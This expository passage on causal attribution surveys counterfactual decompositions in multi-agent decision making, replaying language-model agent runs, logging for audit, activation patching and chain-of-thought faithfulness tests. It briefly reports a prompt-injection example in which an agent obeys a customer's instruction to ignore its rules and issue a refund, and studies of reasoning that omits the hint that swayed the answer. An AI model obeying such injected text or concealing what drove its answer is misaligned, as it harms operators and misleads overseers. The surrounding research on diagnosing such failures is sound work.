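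An analyst can't alter one action in the record and leave the rest as it was, because the change alters the history behind every later decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about language models that interact strategically. The analyst has to generate the later play again. Tracing every path separately would not help much, because there can be exponentially many paths between an action and the outcome, and not all of them have a clear meaning. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) group the paths by whether the influence passes through the agents' later choices or through the environment.

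### Splitting the effect of one action

In their model, the environment is in some state $S_t$ at each step $t$. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $A_{i,t}$ in response to the state, and the state and actions together produce the next state:

$$A_{i,t} = f(S_t,\, U^{A_{i,t}}), \qquad S_{t+1} = f(S_t,\, A_t,\, U^{S_{t+1}})$$

The $U$ terms are independent noise. A complete record of states and actions is called a trajectory.

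Their main example comes from a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. In the trajectory they examine, the treatment failed. At step 10 the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the researchers ask what would have happened if the clinician had given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

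The total counterfactual effect is the expected outcome under the other action, given everything in the trajectory, minus the actual outcome. Here it is 0.82, because treatment would have succeeded with that probability and in fact failed. An intermediate case splits this effect in two:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later choices of clinician and AI | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
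| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The middle row is a cross-world quantity. Clinician and AI act as if the patient had received vasopressors, while the patient has actually received ventilation. The rise from 0 to 0.374 is the total agent-specific effect (ASE), which runs only through later choices. The remaining 0.446 runs through the patient's state. As a formula,

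$$TCFE = ASE - SSE_r$$

where $TCFE$ is the total counterfactual effect and $SSE_r$ is the reverse state-specific effect. To compute $SSE_r$, the analyst starts from the bottom row and takes away the influence of vasopressors on the patient, but leaves the later choices as they are. Success falls from 0.82 to 0.374, so $SSE_r$ is -0.446, and subtracting it adds 0.446. This is Pearl's relation between the total effect and a reversed indirect effect, applied to a chain of actions.

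The reversal is necessary for the same reason as in the loan example. The researchers show this in a grid world where two software actors carry coloured objects to delivery points, following instructions from a Llama 2 language model. In the recorded trajectory, both actors pick up pink objects. When the researchers make one actor pick up a green object instead, the language model sends that actor to the green delivery point by another route. In one sampled replay, the total reward rises from 183.2 to 199.0.

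Each route heavily penalizes an actor with an object of the wrong colour. Changing only the actor's later movements would send it along the green route with a pink object, and changing only the object would send it along the pink route with a green one. Either change alone lowers the reward, but both together raise it, so the two forward effects can't add up to the total effect. The formula with the reversed effect does give the total.

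### Sharing the parts among agents and states

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agent-specific effect among the agents. The value of a group of agents is the effect that arises when only that group responds to the changed action and all other agents repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis case, the published percentages imply about 0.217 for the AI's responses and 0.157 for the clinician's.

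The researchers suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician should perhaps foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. They would therefore leave out the AI's part and give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. This percentage depends on their moral judgement and, as in the loan example, on the order of the changes.

By convention, the method also gives a share of zero to an agent that affects the environment only through other agents, because the analyst sets those agents' actions directly. In the grid world, the language model's share was zero even though it changed its instruction and the actor followed it. This matters for organisations because a manager who only gives orders would also score zero, even if the staff did exactly as they were told.

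In a larger test, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects of clinician and AI did not sum to their joint effect, differing from it by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always summed to it. As the researchers made the simulated clinician trust the AI more, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A sensible measure should produce this result, though the test used only a simulator.

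For the states, they use a different rule. Each state receives a portion of $SSE_r$ in proportion to how much the uncertainty about that effect would shrink if one knew the chance events at that step:

$$\psi_k = \frac{\text{variance removed by knowing the chance events at step } k}{\text{total variance}} \times SSE_r$$

In the sepsis case, nearly all of this part of the effect is attributed to the patient's state at step 13. Someone who knew what that state would have been could predict this part of the effect almost exactly. In a further 437 cases, a few states usually accounted for most of the total.

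A high score thus shows where chance decided the outcome, which may not be where the treatment had the largest effect. In the grid world, the four cells with nonzero scores have the same average penalty, and the less predictable ones score higher. If the environment and the agents' behaviour are fully deterministic, the rule can't divide the effect.

### What the counterfactuals assume about chance

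The 0.82 probability that the patient would have survived does not appear in any record. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced the effect through chosen agents, proved that this effect cannot be determined from data in general. It also proved that the counterfactual version of the effect can be computed under an assumption called noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the values of each variable can be ranked so that more noise never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever values the variable's causes take. The equations used for Anna and Ben satisfy this assumption.

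Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients recover with ventilation and 50% with vasopressors. A patient receives ventilation and does not recover. Under noise monotonicity, 30% of patients would recover with either treatment and another 20% would recover only with vasopressors. This patient belongs to the 70% who do not recover with ventilation, so the chance of recovery with vasopressors would have been 20/70, or about 0.29.

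*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) makes a different assumption. It reuses what was observed as long as the state and action match the record, and draws new values at random once they differ. The patient's failure to recover with ventilation is then no evidence about vasopressors, and the chance is 0.5. As with Anna's probability of 0.45, the records alone can't show which assumption is right.

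Li and colleagues want to train agents, so the choice of assumption matters less to them, because the best policy is the same under either one. But for a verdict on one clinician's action, the difference between 0.29 and 0.5 is large. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their sepsis analysis with five other randomly chosen rankings of the values and reached similar conclusions. That check covered averages over many actions, so the split for a single patient could still depend on the ranking.

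The credit an action gets also depends on the action it is compared with. Li and colleagues divide credit among all the actions in a trajectory by replacing some of them with actions from a baseline policy. In one test, an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. All steps get nearly equal credit when the baseline agent acts at random, but when it walks the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because the baseline agent would have taken them too. The 0.82 is likewise a comparison with vasopressors, and each of the other treatments would have its own total and its own split.

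### Rerunning a language-model agent

Unlike a patient's treatment, a software agent's run can be repeated. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this to find the step that caused a failure. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call made the payment, but it only carried out the agent's earlier decision.

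Shah's software can resample a step from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. To attribute a failure to a step, it keeps all earlier steps as recorded, resamples that step, and lets the agent continue many times. The share of failures among these reruns shows how much the outcome depended on that step.

However, redrawing the action at one step also means redrawing the actions at every later step, so an irrelevant early step seems to matter because the important step after it is redrawn too. Shah therefore identifies the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically detectable effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In the refund case, this is the decision.

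This rule can't handle failures that need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing one while the other stays wrong lowers it to 0.3, so each step seems to account for 0.7. Shapley values divide the 0.91 equally between the two steps. In a test of this kind, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for an irrelevant third step. He validated the software only on synthetic cases with known answers, and his demonstrations used imitation tools.

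*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected one instead of redrawing it. A language model proposes several small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them leads to success. This test is useful for repairs but gives weaker evidence of fault, because a late step that could have made up for an earlier mistake also counts as responsible, and each additional proposal makes it more likely that a step will count as responsible.

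### Fresh and reused randomness

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds on Shah's operations but changes how the later steps run. It compares reruns with fresh randomness, where the later steps draw new random numbers, to reruns with reused randomness, where they draw the same numbers as in the original run. When the numbers are reused, any change in the outcome comes from the altered step.

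Mahale's example is a chain of four steps, each of which yields 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips. Step 1 stands for a retrieval of information, and step 3 for a tool call that copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. Steps 0 and 2 affect nothing. The outcome is

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

In the original run, steps 1 and 3 both yielded 1, so $y$ was 1. These are the average changes when one redraws a single step:

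| Step | Fresh randomness | Reused randomness | Direct effect, later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | -0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, decisive retrieval | -0.50 | -0.50 | -0.25 |
| 2, inert | -0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | -0.05 | -0.05 | -0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws step 1, which lowers the average outcome to 0.5. The inert step therefore gets the same score as the decisive one. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so no number of reruns could distinguish the two steps. With reused randomness, step 1 yields 1 again after step 0 changes, so the inert step scores 0.

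But the decisive step can also score 0. In one run in ten, the random number at step 3 makes the tool call reverse the retrieval. Reusing that number makes the tool call reverse every new retrieval too, so one of the two terms is always 0.5 and the other is 0, and the outcome stays at 0.5 whatever step 1 yields. The retrieval does affect the outcome through each term, but the two effects cancel. If step 3 were fixed at its recorded value, redrawing step 1 would change the outcome by 0.25 on average.

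Exact cancellation requires equal weights, and Mahale kept them equal because that is the worst case for the method. Unequal weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the retrieval's score would be only 0.1 in magnitude on these runs, compared with 0.5 when the tool call copies correctly.

A zero can also mean that redrawing the step never changed it. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the call would give the same action every time. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often a redraw changed the step.

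The last column of the table has a weakness too. To find the direct effect of step 1, the analyst changes the retrieval and holds the tool's result at 1, but with the changed retrieval the tool would return 1 only one time in ten, so the estimate describes behaviour the agent would rarely show. Mahale subtracts this direct effect from the total effect to get the mediated effect. When the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs, the mediated share of the total can exceed one.

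In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, but when randomness was reused, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, since Shah is looking for the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale wants to know whose action made the difference. Shah's answer also depends on the number of reruns. The tool call's effect is only -0.05, so with few reruns it might go undetected, and the rule could select the retrieval instead.

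### Why the chain is easier than a real agent

A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, using a random number. It lays the probabilities of all possible tokens end to end as segments of a line and picks the token whose segment contains the number. A change in the context slightly changes the probabilities, which shifts the boundaries between segments, so the same number may select a different token.

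Mahale calculated how often two such draws agree when 18% of the probability has moved to other tokens. In his synthetic examples, they agreed 63% of the time with 32 possible tokens but only 0.44% of the time with 100,000, where reusing the random numbers is barely better than drawing fresh ones. A technique called maximal coupling compares both sets of probabilities before drawing, and gives 82% agreement with any number of tokens. It keeps the two runs as similar as possible, but the deployed program does not choose tokens this way, so the result is no longer exactly what that program would have done.

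Mahale did not test any of this on a language model. In a real agent, the output of each step usually stays in the context that later steps read. Even a useless step can then alter later probabilities a little, so its effect may not be exactly zero, as the effects of the inert steps in the chain were.

### Errors that travel through memory or the environment

An agent's mistake may remain in its notes, in the conversation, or in the files and databases it works on. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two of these routes for assistants that keep a memory over several rounds of questions. The researchers replace one answer with a correct or an erroneous version, chosen separately for the program that updates the memory and the program that generates the next question. This creates four runs, in which the error enters through memory, through the next question, through both, or not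 at all. The runs then continue independently, and comparing them shows how much harm the error does through each route and whether the two routes interact.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish between the record of past events that an agent reads and the changes those events made to its environment. An analyst who edits the history but holds the environment fixed estimates a controlled direct effect of the history. If the original error also damaged a file, the repaired history no longer matches the file, and the agent faces a situation that would never arise. To find the total effect, the analyst has to rerun the process from before the error or repair both the history and the file.

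Two studies they review show that either route can have a strong effect. In repeated social dilemmas, replacing all but two of 80 past rounds with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. In the software benchmark ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the code from earlier repairs.

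### What an operator would have to record

Nobody at the bank could see Anna's $u$ values, but the operator of a software agent could store the random numbers behind each step. Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that allows causal attribution, with European law on high-risk systems in mind, and groups them by level:

| Level | What the record makes possible | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
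| 0 | General monitoring | Documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| 1 | Reconstructing the run | Order and type of steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the decision |
| 2 | Rerunning a step with everything else unchanged | Source of each random number, token probabilities, model, software and hardware versions, side effects of each tool, and outside data as the tools read them |
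| 3 | An attribution that can withstand challenge | Logs kept as long as the documentation, a way to join logs held by different companies, and effects with their signs and the number of undefined cases |

The levels are cumulative, and most monitoring software already reaches level 1. The most urgent requirement for level 2 is that each random number depend only on the run, the step and the number of the rerun. If it depended on how many numbers the program had already drawn, an altered run would soon use different random numbers, and the analysis would become one with fresh randomness without anyone noticing. Meeting this requirement takes no extra work at the design stage, but nobody can add it later. Storing the token probabilities is the most expensive requirement.

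Some steps, such as a payment, can't safely be repeated. The replay software must block them from running again and record that it did so. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification. Mahale also planned an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight are the ones that caused the decision, but did not run it for lack of a live system.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a record can seem complete when it isn't. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. This happened because the saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored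 that as well, all 24 continuations matched the original.

Five copies restored from the same state all agreed in every case, so comparing copies would not have revealed the mistake. The final grade never differed either, because the program repeated failed calls until they succeeded. It is therefore unknown how much such errors change a real agent's behaviour.

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026, including *DoVer*, *REFLECT* and *Who&When Pro*, rerun agents from an intermediate point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that neither these studies nor Shah's report how often an unaltered replay matches the original run. *AgentLocate* defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but it has a language model estimate which step that is from the transcript instead of rerunning the agent. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best model judging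 from transcripts found the right step only about 14% of the time.

Companies that rent a model may be unable to replay it exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and the answers differed in all four comparisons, though that is a very small sample. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. A company that can't replay a model exactly can still run the agent many times with fresh randomness and compare the averages, but this method can't distinguish the inert step from the decisive one in Mahale's chain.

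## Parts of a language model treated as mediators

A single decision by a language model leaves only the input and output text to examine, whereas an agent's run also leaves a record of steps. Some researchers therefore look for mediators among the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The mediator may be an internal representation of toxicity, or of something that only tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. The refusal would read the same in either case, but a model that responds to toxicity itself is more likely to behave well on new requests.

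### Copying an activation from one run into another

A language model represents each token of its input by a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The values that a component of the model computes for a particular input are the component's activation. To test whether a component mediates the effect of a word on the answer, researchers copy its activation from one run into another, which they call activation patching:

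1. Run the model on the original input and record the answer.
2. Run it on an altered input and store the component's activation.
3. Run it on the original input again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. Let everything after it respond.
4. Compare the new answer with the recorded one.

The altered input determines what the test measures. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, says that the altered input essentially defines the task.

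Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The outcome $y$ is the probability that the model continues with "he", divided by the probability that it continues with "she". In the altered prompt, "man" replaces "nurse". With 0 for "nurse", 1 for "man" and $z$ for the component's activation, the effects are

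$$TE = \frac{y_1}{y_0} - 1, \qquad NDE = \frac{y_{1,z_0}}{y_0} - 1, \qquad NIE = \frac{y_{0,z_1}}{y_0} - 1$$

These are Pearl's natural effects, expressed as proportions of the original value. In the table, the top and bottom rows come from Vig and colleagues' example, and the two middle rows are invented:

| Word in the prompt | Run that supplies the component's activation | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
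|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 |
| nurse | man | 0.70 |
| man | nurse | 10.5 |
| man | man | 13.1 |

The total effect is 13.1/0.14 - 1, or about 93. The indirect effect through the component is 0.70/0.14 - 1 = 4, and the direct effect, which runs through the rest of the model, is 10.5/0.14 - 1 = 74. They sum to less than the total because the component interacts with the rest of the model. Changing the component's activation adds 0.56 to the ratio when the prompt has "nurse" but 2.6 when it has "man".

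The middle rows are cross-world quantities. For Anna, such a quantity depended on equations that nobody could check, but here a researcher can run the program and observe the result for a single prompt, without assuming anything about unobserved factors. Vig and colleagues point out that the fundamental problem of causal inference therefore does not arise. This is the main advantage of looking for mediators inside the model, but doing so requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

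The advantage also disappears when researchers can't overwrite the mediator separately. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer from a question's meaning or from its wording, and treated the wording as the mediator. To measure the indirect effect, they needed a question with its original meaning but with the wording it would have had after a change in meaning. Hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both the meaning and the wording, and no question has the new wording with the old meaning. They therefore used an approximation, hiding a neighbouring word that the calculation doesn't need.

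### Gender bias in GPT-2

For their main experiment, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced professions stereotyped as female with "man" and those stereotyped as male with "woman". In GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, the average total effect was 112. In a copy with random weights, it was 0.12, so the model had learned the bias during training.

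Vig and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. Copying the activations of all neurons at the profession word reproduces the whole effect by definition, but copying just 4% of them was enough to match it. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. They conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Ten neurons that each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, regardless of the others, would have separate effects of 0.6, summing to 6, but a joint effect of about 109. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, so the ratio may not explain the whole gap.

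The tests of attention heads, the components that move information between words, used longer prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model could continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The altered prompt replaced "she" with "he". Copying 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as copying all of them, and the six most useful were all in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 linked the pronoun to the person the stereotype would suggest. Unlike the neurons, the heads acted almost independently, and their separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect.

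These figures come from prompts selected because they showed the bias. Vig and colleagues excluded prompts with a negative or small total effect, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. An engineer can use the result to decide where to look when the model follows the stereotype, but can learn less from it about how the model treats an arbitrary sentence.

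### Choosing the internal mediator

Neurons and heads are the parts that a model's designers built, but the model need not store its concepts in them one by one. It may store a concept as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons:

$$d = \alpha a_1 + \beta a_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the neurons' activations, and researchers have to find the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$, because the model doesn't contain them. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. These directions are the learned features. Mueller and colleagues compare the options:

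| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | Holds so much information that its effect explains little |
| Neuron | Small, and researchers can test each one | Often responds to unrelated things, such as animal names and one-digit numbers |
| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons, and shows how the model connects words | Usually has several roles |
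| Direction or group of directions chosen to match a concept | Can capture a concept spread over many neurons | Usually requires a hypothesis and labelled examples |
| Learned feature | Often easier to name, and needs no hypothesis in advance | Rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and someone has to label it |

They recommend choosing mediators according to the purpose of the analysis. Layers, neurons or heads may be enough to find where a behaviour arises. Someone with a clear hypothesis about how the model does a task can test it with directions that match the steps in that hypothesis. They suggest learned features as a starting point for explaining behaviour without such a hypothesis. They also cite a 2023 finding that the places identified by causal tests are not the best places to edit a model, so locating a behaviour doesn't necessarily show how to repair it.

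Suppose Anna's bank used a language model and told her that head 10 in layer 5 mediated the decision to refuse her. This could be correct and still mean nothing to her. Learned features come closer to a readable explanation, but their labels are often both too broad and too narrow. A feature labelled "city names" may stay inactive for some cities and respond to things other than cities.

### Putting the effects into words

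Several recent studies use measured effects to describe what components do in terms people can understand. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three groups of attention heads that let a model continue an abstract pattern. The first group turns words into symbols, the second continues the sequence of symbols, and the third retrieves the word that the next symbol stands for. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looks for components that carry one ingredient of an answer. In a hypothetical example, one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the currency of Japan. If copying a component's output from the Japan prompt into the France prompt makes the model answer "Tokyo", the component carries the country but not the kind of answer wanted.

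In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write the explanation. They copy activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes and to what. Using many such results, they train this explainer to take a copied activation and a question about it, and to state in plain words what the copying would do. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the intervention.

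They also trained explainers to describe learned features and to say which parts of an input matter. On all three tasks they found that a model explains itself better than other models explain it. For features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language-model judge scored the explanations against existing labels, on a scale up to 100:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
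| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after learning to translate the smaller model's activations | 74.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |

The close relative did as well as the model itself, and the larger model nearly caught up once it could translate the activations. The advantage may therefore come from sharing an internal format with the target, and a separate explainer might work equally well. The trained model is also explaining an earlier version of itself, since training changes it. The existing labels are a weak standard too. When another program used them to predict how active each feature would be, its predictions correlated with the real values at only about 0.43 on average, so an explainer that reproduced every label would still describe many features badly.

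### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a mediator that anyone can read, so it would be a convenient explanation if the answer depended on it. A common test is to add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to C but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

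Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test is too strict, because reasoning can leave something out and still be part of how the model reached its answer. They tried three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The hint was the professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked the correct option in examples and the suggested option in the question. In every combination, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that accompanied a switched answer failed the test. Another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and its judgements matched the researchers' own 80% of the time.

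They then applied two other tests to the texts that had failed. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. This fixes the mediator at a stated value, as a controlled direct effect does. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with Llama 3.2 3B and black squares. In the second, they retrained the model to forget single steps of the reasoning and then asked for an answer without any reasoning. For the same model, at least half of the texts that allowed this test contained a step that mattered. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with more texts passing the three-dots test and fewer passing the forgetting test, so the verdict on a model can depend on which test the analyst uses.

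A mediation analysis can estimate more directly how much of the hint's influence passes through the model's written reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, researchers give the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. To measure the direct effect, they give it the question with the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that the reasoning can carry part of the hint's influence even when it never mentions the hint. They report that their findings extend to larger models and to models trained for reasoning.

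This shows that such reasoning sometimes influences the answer, but the reasoning can still be a misleading explanation. A model might write a one-sided argument for C because of the professor's opinion, and then choose C because of the argument. The argument would be a mediator, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the professor's opinion had prompted it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a user normally sees one response, and a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each response would give an 89% chance that at least one of 16 did. Drawing more responses made little difference with the metadata tag or the black squares.

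### States that never occur and parts that compensate

An intervention may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach. In the "nurse" run with the copied activation, one component responds to "man" while the others respond to "nurse", and perhaps no text would produce this combination. Researchers often replace an activation with zero or with an average over many inputs, which can take the model further from its normal states. Mahale avoided removing steps from agents' runs for the same reason.

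Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, show how large the resulting error can be in a different kind of network, which compresses records and then reconstructs them. An earlier method varied every internal unit between -3 and 3 and measured the change in the output. If a unit's normal values have a standard deviation of 0.1, this range reaches 30 standard deviations from the centre. Assuming that the output responds in proportion, the method overstates the unit's influence tenfold. Roy and colleagues instead vary each unit in proportion to its normal spread.

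Components can also compensate for one another. Suppose two attention heads can supply the word "Paris", but the second does so only if the first has not. Removing the first head leaves the answer unchanged, so its measured effect is zero even though it produced the answer. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that observed such compensation among attention heads. Holding the second head at its recorded activation would reveal the first head's role, just as holding the failed check fixed revealed the role of Alice's sex. However, the researcher has to know which of the many other heads to hold.

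*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, advises researchers not to rely on a single intervention. Copying the activation should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and the result should hold for new examples. Copying unrelated activations should have no such effect. These checks make a mistake less likely, although a component that matters can fail the removal check if other parts of the model compensate for its loss.

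### When analysts choose different settings

In the "nurse" example, one could ask how much of the gap between the two runs the component closes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses a score of this kind:

$$\frac{\text{result with the copied activation} - \text{result of the receiving run}}{\text{result of the run copied from} - \text{result of the receiving run}}$$

The four ratios from the table give different answers, depending on the direction of copying and on whether the analyst uses the ratios themselves or their logarithms:

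| | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Man" activation copied into the "nurse" run | 4% | 35% |
| "Nurse" activation copied into the "man" run | 20% | 5% |

The model and the component are the same in all four cells. Vig and colleagues ran into a similar problem with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The bias seemed concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the possible answers, but not under another.

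Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter. He used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Software searches the model for a circuit, the set of connections between components that supposedly produces the behaviour. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of replacing activations, the measure of success and the prompts, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations he tried, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the required standard.

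A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour arises in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed for 73.2% of the pairs of settings. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behaviour arises in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it arises in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

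Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of the pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but the 27.1% figure may make them look too reliable, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the full statements differed for 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on size.

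The measure of success mattered most, but the statements still differed for 59.4% of pairs that used the same measure, so agreeing on one setting would not be enough. Two typical circuits shared only 4% of their connections and agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were not different descriptions of one mechanism.

This is a single-author preprint about one task and one small model from 2019. The searches used fast approximations, which Mueller and colleagues warn are not always accurate, so exact interventions might agree more often. The study also counts every combination of settings equally, including any that an experienced analyst would avoid. The percentages may not carry over to current models, but a circuit found with one group of settings is weak evidence until someone tries others.

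*CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and reports how often each connection recurs, which separates a stable core from parts that depend on the settings and from noise. The tests so far cover models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts. A connection that recurs often is robust to the settings tried, but Mahale notes that perfectly stable evidence can still track the wrong thing. For example, if every setting removes one head at a time, they may all miss a head because another head compensates for its removal.

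## Why one effect can be divided in several ways

Searches for circuits in GPT-2 gave different results because the analyst used different settings. The division of an effect into direct and indirect parts can vary even when nobody disputes the data, the causal graph or the estimates. In the loan example, the direct part of the 28-point gap is 16 points (57%) if the analyst changes the group first, but 10 points (36%) if the analyst changes the incomes first. The bank could therefore attribute most of the gap to income while its critics attribute most of it to how the software treats the groups, and both would have calculated correctly.

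### Where to put the interaction

The answers differ because group and income interact. The 20-point deduction for group 1 applies only to high earners, so the average deduction is larger when the analyst keeps the incomes of group 0, where high earners are more common. The 6-point difference is the interaction, and collecting more data would not remove it.

Parts that add up to the total despite an interaction generally do so because one of them absorbs it, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes. These are the main options for the loans, in points of the gap:

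| Method | Direct | Through income | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the group first | 16 | 12 | |
| Change the incomes first | 10 | 18 | |
| Average the two orders | 13 | 15 | |
| Separate the interaction, starting from group 0 | 16 | 18 | -6 |
| Separate the interaction, starting from group 1 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

Reporting both orders shows how much the answer depends on the order chosen, and each figure corresponds to a possible reform. The gap would shrink by 10 points if the bank stopped the deduction today, and by 16 if it waited until the groups' incomes were equal. But the number of orders grows quickly with the number of mediators. Two mediators, one of which affects the other, create four routes from group to decision, which an analyst can switch in 24 orders. Three mediators, each affecting all later ones, create eight routes and 40,320 orders.

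Averaging, as the Shapley value does, produces a single answer for any number of routes. However, no reform of the bank's software would close 13 points of the gap, either now or after incomes became equal. The average also splits the interaction equally between the two parts by convention. Someone who holds the bank responsible for its deduction, whatever caused the incomes, could reasonably object to this split.

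Reporting the interaction separately shows how much of the gap is open to dispute. Its sign depends on which group is the starting point, because the direct and indirect parts add up to more than the gap when starting from group 0 and less than the gap when starting from group 1.

Many published analyses avoid the choice by assuming no interaction and, like Wright, multiplying the coefficients along the path. According to Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, this product generally matches a causal indirect effect only if, among other conditions, the mediator's effect does not depend on the factor. They reviewed mediation analyses published in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 and found that fewer than 4% used the causal methods that drop this condition.

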